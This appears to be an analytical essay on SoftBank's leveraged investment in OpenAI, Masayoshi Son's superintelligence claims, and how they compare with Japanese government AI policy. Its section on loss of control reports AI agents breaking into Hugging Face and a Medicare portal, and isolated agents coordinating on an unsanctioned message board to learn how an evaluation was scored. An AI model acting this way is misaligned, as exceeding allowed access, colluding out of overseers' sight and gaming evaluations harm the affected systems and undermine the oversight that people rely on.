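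Clavel called the 9.75% interest rate "very reasonable" given how much OpenAI had risen in value. OpenAI's past growth supports this, since its value has risen by almost half since the February deal. But SoftBank has to pay the interest in the years ahead, and for OpenAI to keep growing by 9.75% a year until 2034, it would have to be worth about $2.6 trillion by then.

### If OpenAI falls or lists late

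A fall in OpenAI's value would first reduce SoftBank's profits, because SoftBank revalues its shares in OpenAI every quarter and counts the change as a gain or loss. Gains on the shares helped it earn 1.83 trillion yen in the first three months of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026). A 10% drop in OpenAI's value from $1.25 trillion would produce a loss of about $16 billion. SoftBank's loss for July to September, turbines included, was $7 billion.

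Such a loss would be on paper and would not require SoftBank to pay out cash. The debt is the greater danger. SoftBank aims to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35% in an emergency. Suppose, in round numbers, that it has $60 billion of net debt and $300 billion of holdings, of which $160 billion is in OpenAI. Its ratio is 20%. If OpenAI's value halves and nothing else changes, the holdings shrink to $220 billion and the ratio rises to 27%, which is over the normal limit but manageable.

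SoftBank's other large holdings would probably lose value too. They include Arm, whose value also depends on AI. SoftBank also hopes to list a data centre company, SB Energy, at up to $50 billion, and OpenAI is an investor in SB Energy and one of its customers. If every holding in the example halved in value, the ratio would reach 40%, past the emergency limit. Son would then have to sell assets in a bad market, raise new capital, or break SoftBank's own rule.

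A delayed listing would be less dramatic, but SoftBank has to pay its interest from other money until OpenAI goes public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company won't do so in 2026 because of safety concerns about AI. Once it does, SoftBank's preferred shares will become ordinary shares with a daily market price, which SoftBank could sell or pledge to banks far more easily.

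Waiting one more year for OpenAI to list would be expensive but probably bearable, since SoftBank's policy is to hold enough cash to repay at least two years of maturing bonds. A longer delay would leave SoftBank still waiting when the $11.87 billion bank loan falls due in September 2028. Companies also tend to put off listings when share prices are low, so SoftBank could easily face a late listing and a fall in OpenAI's value at the same time.

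### "Blasphemy against AI"

Son was unmoved by such worries at the annual shareholder meeting in June 2026. He said SoftBank would lead in all four parts of his planned ASI platform (models, chips, infrastructure and robots), and he dismissed talk of a bubble as "blasphemy against AI". (The Next Web's headline has the milder "an insult".)

Son has a stronger position in chips and robots than in models. SoftBank controls the chip designer Arm, and in 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB. For models it relies on OpenAI, and its 13% stake does not give it control. Altman can delay OpenAI's listing, which SoftBank's lenders would like to see, and Son can't overrule him.

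SoftBank's shares reached a record of 8,632 yen the same month. By mid-October they had fallen 38%, and the cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default had risen 24%. By 11 November the shares had lost more than half their value.

Reuters reported doubts from several analysts and investors. David Gibson of MST Financial said SoftBank used to bet on many numbers at the roulette table, but "now it's red or black, either lose everything or gain everything". James Athey, a bond manager at Marlborough, was avoiding high-yield bonds in general. He said SoftBank would not be the first place to look even if he were buying them, because it was "so concentrated and so all-in".

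An investor could expect superintelligence by 2034 and still refuse to buy SoftBank's bond, for fear that the company will run short of cash in 2029. The bond pays the same 9.75% whether OpenAI ends up worth $3 trillion or $30 trillion, but a bondholder can lose most of the principal if SoftBank fails. A shareholder who believes Son's forecasts can accept a high risk of ruin for the chance of an enormous gain.

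AI could also succeed while OpenAI does badly. Its rival Anthropic was planning a stock market listing in November 2026, and some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion but still more than OpenAI's latest valuation. Google and low-cost Chinese developers are competing for the same customers. Dan Baker, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that if AI takes over a big chunk of the work now done by human brains, it is hard to see how SoftBank's investments would not be very successful. He is probably right about the portfolio as a whole, because Arm could profit from chips for any developer's models, but SoftBank's largest investment, and the one that relies most on borrowing, is in OpenAI alone.

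Son's record can support either side. He made a fortune for SoftBank on Alibaba, but he also put $16 billion into the office-rental company WeWork, which went bankrupt. On the narrower question of SoftBank's debt, the creditors have the better argument. Calling their doubts blasphemy defends the technology, which many of them accept, but does not address when SoftBank has to repay them.

Son's finance chief, Goto, now sounds more like the creditors. On 10 November he said that this was not the time to invest aggressively, citing falling share prices and more expensive credit. News had broken four days earlier that SoftBank was investing in OpenAI again.

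### The joint venture in Japan

Son and Altman announced a smaller project in Tokyo in February 2025, two weeks after Stargate. They planned a joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology to large Japanese companies under the name "Cristal intelligence", later spelled "Crystal". The product was to connect AI agents to a company's data and systems so that the agents could do work such as writing reports and answering customers. SoftBank also said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its group companies.

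The venture, SB OAI Japan, launched nine months later, on 5 November 2025. SoftBank Corp. (2025), the group's Japanese telecoms arm, described Crystal intelligence as a package of OpenAI's latest products with a service to integrate them into each customer's systems. The company planned to launch it in 2026. There is little public evidence of what the venture has sold since.

The service of fitting the model to each company could matter more than the model itself, because a Japanese manufacturer can already buy access to OpenAI's software directly. The manufacturer may have decades of records in old formats and approval procedures that few outsiders understand, and an installer with local staff could earn its fee by adapting the software to them. SoftBank's own $3 billion a year would be weak evidence of the service's value to other companies. A better test would be how many unrelated companies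 pay for Crystal intelligence and renew their contracts after the first year.

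## Where Son and the government disagree, and where they agree

Son has not mentioned Society 5.0 by name in any known speech, interview or annual message, so this section compares his statements with documents that officials wrote for other purposes. The two sides came closest to a debate in October 2023. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told a science forum in Kyoto that he hoped generative AI would make society more convenient, but that disinformation and privacy risks needed attention, Quartz reported. The same week, Son, who was worried about what would happen to people without AI, told Japanese companies to "wake up".

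### Should Japan plan for superhuman AI?

In June 2026 Son told CNBC that he expected superintelligence in about two years, according to Asianet Newsable. He said that AI would build OpenAI's next model because engineers would no longer be smart enough. This is a better reason to expect rapid progress than his comparisons with neurons, since AI systems that improve their successors could speed it up further. If his forecast is right, superintelligence will arrive before Japan's latest five-year Science Basic Plan is half over.

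Son was vaguer in October, on a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone. When the host asked whether his timetable had sped up, he gave no date. He said that AI a thousand times as clever as people, however one defined that, would be intelligent enough to start innovating. The fullest written account of the interview is *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, from the Chinese site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

Some of the government's own advisers expect slower progress. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office published opinions from the expert working groups helping to revise the AI Basic Plan. It did not name the speakers, who were not speaking for the cabinet. In the group on industry, members said that models would not reach anything like AGI straight away, and that the extreme acceleration of recent years would not continue. They doubted that Japan could win by competing directly with countries that were years ahead and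 had vastly larger budgets. They preferred physical AI, which controls robots and other machines, and "vertical" AI, which developers build for a single industry using that industry's data.

The forecast of a slowdown has been inaccurate so far, as METR's November figures on task length showed. But the argument about scale is good and doesn't depend on that forecast. The state's 2026 budget for a Japanese foundation model for robots (a general model that companies can adapt to their own machines) is 387.3 billion yen, or about $2.5 billion. SoftBank paid OpenAI four times that amount in October.

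The ruling Liberal Democratic Party took the prospect of AGI more seriously in its white paper of 19 May 2026. The paper opened with Shane Legg's warning, made at a party hearing, of an enormous transformation. The party then asked the economy ministry to develop an AI agent system that matches the world's top models by 2027. The panel members had thought Japan would lose a very similar race.

The party also backs industry-specific AI, but it admits that general models may one day replace specialised ones. For Japanese companies, whether that happens matters more than the exact date of AGI. Suppose a maker of ball bearings spends three years recording its inspectors at work and training a model to spot faults. If a general model learns the same job in the second year from a manual and a few hundred photographs, the firm has wasted the money it spent on its own model, but it still has recordings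 that no rival can download. The recordings are a sensible investment either way, but the specialised model pays off only if general models improve slowly.

Japan could therefore follow most of the panel's industrial advice without accepting its forecast. The greater risk is in public institutions that take years to change. The white paper notes that identity checks, legal liability, taxation and social security are all designed around a human applicant or a responsible person. It recommends that Japan redesign them for a time when AI agents sign contracts and place orders. That work would be useful even if Son were wrong about superintelligence, because such agents already exist.

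### What people would still decide

In Society 5.0, the government promised citizens a central role in decisions, whereas in Son's future they mostly receive benefits such as cures, safe roads and free time. On the Blackstone podcast, he said people would no longer have to do what they did not want to do. With robots doing the washing-up, he said, they could spend more time on sport, family and friends.

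This view has much merit. A cancer patient wants a cure more than a say in the search for one. Abundance can also make some hard choices unnecessary. In the hill town, if self-driving cars became cheap enough to send one to the hamlets whenever somebody called, nobody would have to weigh those residents' access to a clinic against everyone else's time.

Other choices would remain, such as whether to use a plot of land for a data centre or a rice field. A superintelligence could advise on which to prefer, but it could not put both on the same plot. The white paper calls on officials to win residents' understanding when companies build data centres in the regions.

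The Cabinet Office's working group on "human capability" tried to describe what people need to keep making such choices. Its draft centres on human agency and lists five components: setting one's own questions, critical judgement, accountability, qualities such as empathy and persistence, and a sense of one's own worth. The group also contrasted "plurality", in which different people talk to one another and contribute their own values, with the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human understanding. This contrast is probably the closest an official paper comes to discussing Son's vision.

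Members worried about "AI shallow thinking", in which people read a complete and plausible answer and feel that they have thought about the question. Son, by contrast, told the podcast that arguing with AI makes him use his brain more. He said he uses it for about three hours a day during the week and perhaps seven at weekends. He may well be right about himself, but he had decades of practice at making decisions before he had a chatbot to argue with, and the group was most worried about children who will have had none. The group did not have much evidence either. One member described the idea that AI weakens people's abilities as a hypothesis, and the group's draft called for research on how growing up in artificial environments affects children.

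Son and the government also disagree about how people should think of AI. Son calls ASI a partner and the AI he uses now a "thought partner". The group heard the view that treating AI as a companion or partner itself damages human capability. One member said that teenagers use AI better than any other generation and are also the most afraid of it.

The podcast host asked Son whether he would let ChatGPT pick the starting line-up for his baseball team, the SoftBank Hawks. He said no, because that was the general manager's job and part of the fun. The working group made much the same point about board games, which people still play even though AI can beat the best players. Baseball is an easy case, however, because a bad line-up does little harm.

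For decisions with more at stake, the white paper offers a better reason to keep people in charge. The party uses "what only humans can do" to mean the values for which people should take final responsibility, not the tasks they do best. Each new model would surpass people at more tasks, and Son's ASI would surpass them at all of them, but people could still keep final responsibility. For example, a town could let AI draw up every bus timetable and still require the council to answer for any residents the buses don't serve.

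The weakness of this answer is that responsibility can become a formality. The Cabinet Office's advisers warned that organisations might keep a person in the loop only to take the blame. They also warned that, as AI grows more accurate, people could become unable to check it, or managers could trust it over the person who does. With an AI 10,000 times as intelligent as its supervisor, these problems would arise every day. Putting a human on the loop instead would not remove them, because the people who designed the process would still need a way to tell whether it was doing what they intended.

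### Speed, misuse and loss of control

On 4 October 2026, Son spoke in Kyoto at a side event of the yearly science forum that Kishida had addressed three years earlier. He said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*). He added, "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," and said countries had to build trust to control the threat.

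Son spoke in Kyoto beside Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had come to launch a declaration endorsed by 17 countries. It was about speeding up research with robotic laboratories that could run hundreds of experiments at once. Son's call for joint control went well beyond the declaration.

Bloomberg reported the warning in the context of recent security breaches by AI models. OpenAI, SoftBank's largest AI investment, was responsible for some of the most serious. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In June,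 an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age (November 2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government did not hear of it until September.

These agents were in OpenAI's hands, so they had not fallen into the wrong ones. Misuse means a person directs a capable system to do harm, whereas loss of control means the system does harm nobody asked for. Son's phrase "the wrong hands" describes misuse, and ifeng, a Chinese news portal, even translates it as the hands of criminals. However, Wallstreetcn reports that he also called powerful AI models a far graver threat than conflict among humans, which could cover both risks.

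The Blackstone interview came out within days of the speech. nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), an English summary dated 13 October, embeds the original video. The summary is unreliable on some points, since it credits Son with predictions about longer lives and personalised education that 华尔街见闻 attributes to Blackstone's chairman, Stephen Schwarzman. But both accounts report that Son opposed slowing AI down and said technical progress would itself solve the safety problems.

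Son disagreed when the host presented OpenAI's view that the industry had not solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) or monitoring well enough to justify continuing to scale up at maximum speed. This made him less cautious than OpenAI, the company he was backing. He compared AI to cars, saying that societies made rules against drunk driving and running red lights instead of giving up driving. He said people should likewise defend against cyberattacks with better technology and teach AI agents to be kind and behave well.

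The speech and the interview are consistent on misuse. A more capable model can find flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do, and defenders may lose that advantage if they alone slow down. Countries can also agree to keep dangerous systems away from criminals while still building better ones.

The risk of losing control is harder to reconcile with rapid development. If a developer releases a stronger model every few months, its staff have less time to learn how the last one behaves. Better models can help them monitor other models, but only if the staff can check the monitoring model. Teaching an agent good manners is also something OpenAI said the industry did not yet know how to do reliably. Son's comparison with cars offers limited support for moving fast, since traffic rules include speed limits.

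Some of Son's other remarks make trust between countries harder. At the announcement of an AI deal with President Emmanuel Macron of France, he said that the United States and China were going fast, and that Europe, Japan and the rest of Asia must "go fast not to be left out". CEOInterviews' *Masayoshi Son on AI impact* quotes him calling this a matter of national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk's extraterrestrial data center idea*, reports that in June he had argued for building data centres on Earth now, rather than in orbit, because "he who strikes first wins". A government that took this advice would have little reason to wait for its rivals or to tell them where its own models had failed.

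Son and Japan's government both want speed, but Son wants more capable models sooner, while the government mainly wants faster adoption of AI. The working group on institutions recommended a "try it first" attitude and rules that officials would keep revising. Its members wanted more caution where AI could endanger life, health or human rights.

For safety, the government relies heavily on its AI Safety Institute. The first AI Basic Plan called for roughly doubling the institute's staff at once, with its British counterpart as the benchmark for size. Under the April proposals, the institute would also test advanced models, including agents and physical AI, and share information about incidents with the defence ministry and other agencies. Some members doubted that it had enough staff to do everything the public might expect. Even with enough staff, it could examine American models but could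 not stop American companies from training new ones. Japan therefore needs the international cooperation Son called for in Kyoto, probably more than he does.

### Who gains?

Son treats public benefit and profit as linked. In July 2026 he said that AI would "transform our lives completely, and do so in a way that generates profits", according to WSB-TV's *SoftBank Group's CEO says $5 trillion a year needed globally* (2026). But the profits may not go to the people whose lives AI transforms.

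SoftBank's largest AI commitments are in the United States, but the Japanese cabinet wants data centres, models and applications in Japan. The cabinet hopes to make the country less dependent on others and to reduce its "digital deficit", the gap between what Japan pays abroad for digital services and what it earns from them. SoftBank plans to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products, more than the state's 2026 budget for its robot foundation model, though not all of SoftBank's spending would come from Japan.

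Even so, a data centre in Texas can bring orders to factories in Japan. According to the white paper, Japanese firms hold 28% of the world market for chip-making equipment, 53% of the market for the main chip materials, and 78% of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. The party also wants Japanese companies to supply power and cooling equipment to foreign projects.

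The party uses "AI sovereignty" to mean that Japan keeps control in areas such as defence, infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, while using good foreign technology elsewhere. Son's American investments are compatible with that, but they do little to give Japan control of a model it could run on its own.

The state has paid SoftBank to help with this part. SoftBank Corp.'s subsidiary SB Intuitions develops Japanese-language models. The economy ministry awarded SoftBank Corp. about 5.3 billion yen in 2023 and up to 42.1 billion yen in 2024 for computers to develop AI, and promised about 30 billion yen for a data centre in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido. The three awards total roughly $490 million, less than 1% of what SoftBank has invested in OpenAI.

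In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks planned a new company to build a domestic foundation model, with about 1 trillion yen of state support over five years. The 2026 budget includes 387.3 billion yen for a model of this kind, but that figure covers the whole programme, not SoftBank's share.

The subsidies make Son and the government partners in a limited sense. The government gets computing power in Japan, and SoftBank gets help paying for it. The arrangement does not require Son to share the government's view of the human role, or the government to believe in ASI.

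Son and the government agree most closely about robots, one of the four parts of Son's planned ASI platform. In Kyoto, Son said that AI would be ready to help robots act in the physical world from 2027. He told the Blackstone podcast that SoftBank had more than 30 robotics companies in its portfolio and had begun mass production at a factory where robots make robots.

The panel members wanted Japan to concentrate on the same field for a different reason. Japanese factories hold records of skilled work that robots could learn from and that foreign developers cannot collect from the internet. SoftBank has capital and robots but needs that knowledge. Getting it will be difficult because the records are spread across many companies that fear losing their trade secrets. At a meeting on data strategy, one participant complained that the country had discussed data for years and nothing had changed.

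SoftBank could also both reduce and increase Japan's dependence on foreign AI. It builds computing capacity in Japan with public money, while its joint venture with OpenAI offers to connect an American model to Japanese companies' records. The white paper treats the software that organises such records for AI as the core of industry-specific AI. It warns that a few foreign firms are beginning to dominate this software and says Japan urgently needs a domestic alternative. The party similarly fears that an early foreign lead in self-driving cars could become permanent, because their software improves with more driving data.

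If the partnership used OpenAI's model in factory robots, Japan would depend on a company in California to relieve its shortage of workers. The robots might do better work than with a model that SoftBank trained and ran in Hokkaido, but they could stop if OpenAI withdrew its model. Son would profit in either case, but robots using SoftBank's model should keep working even if an American supplier withdrew its own.
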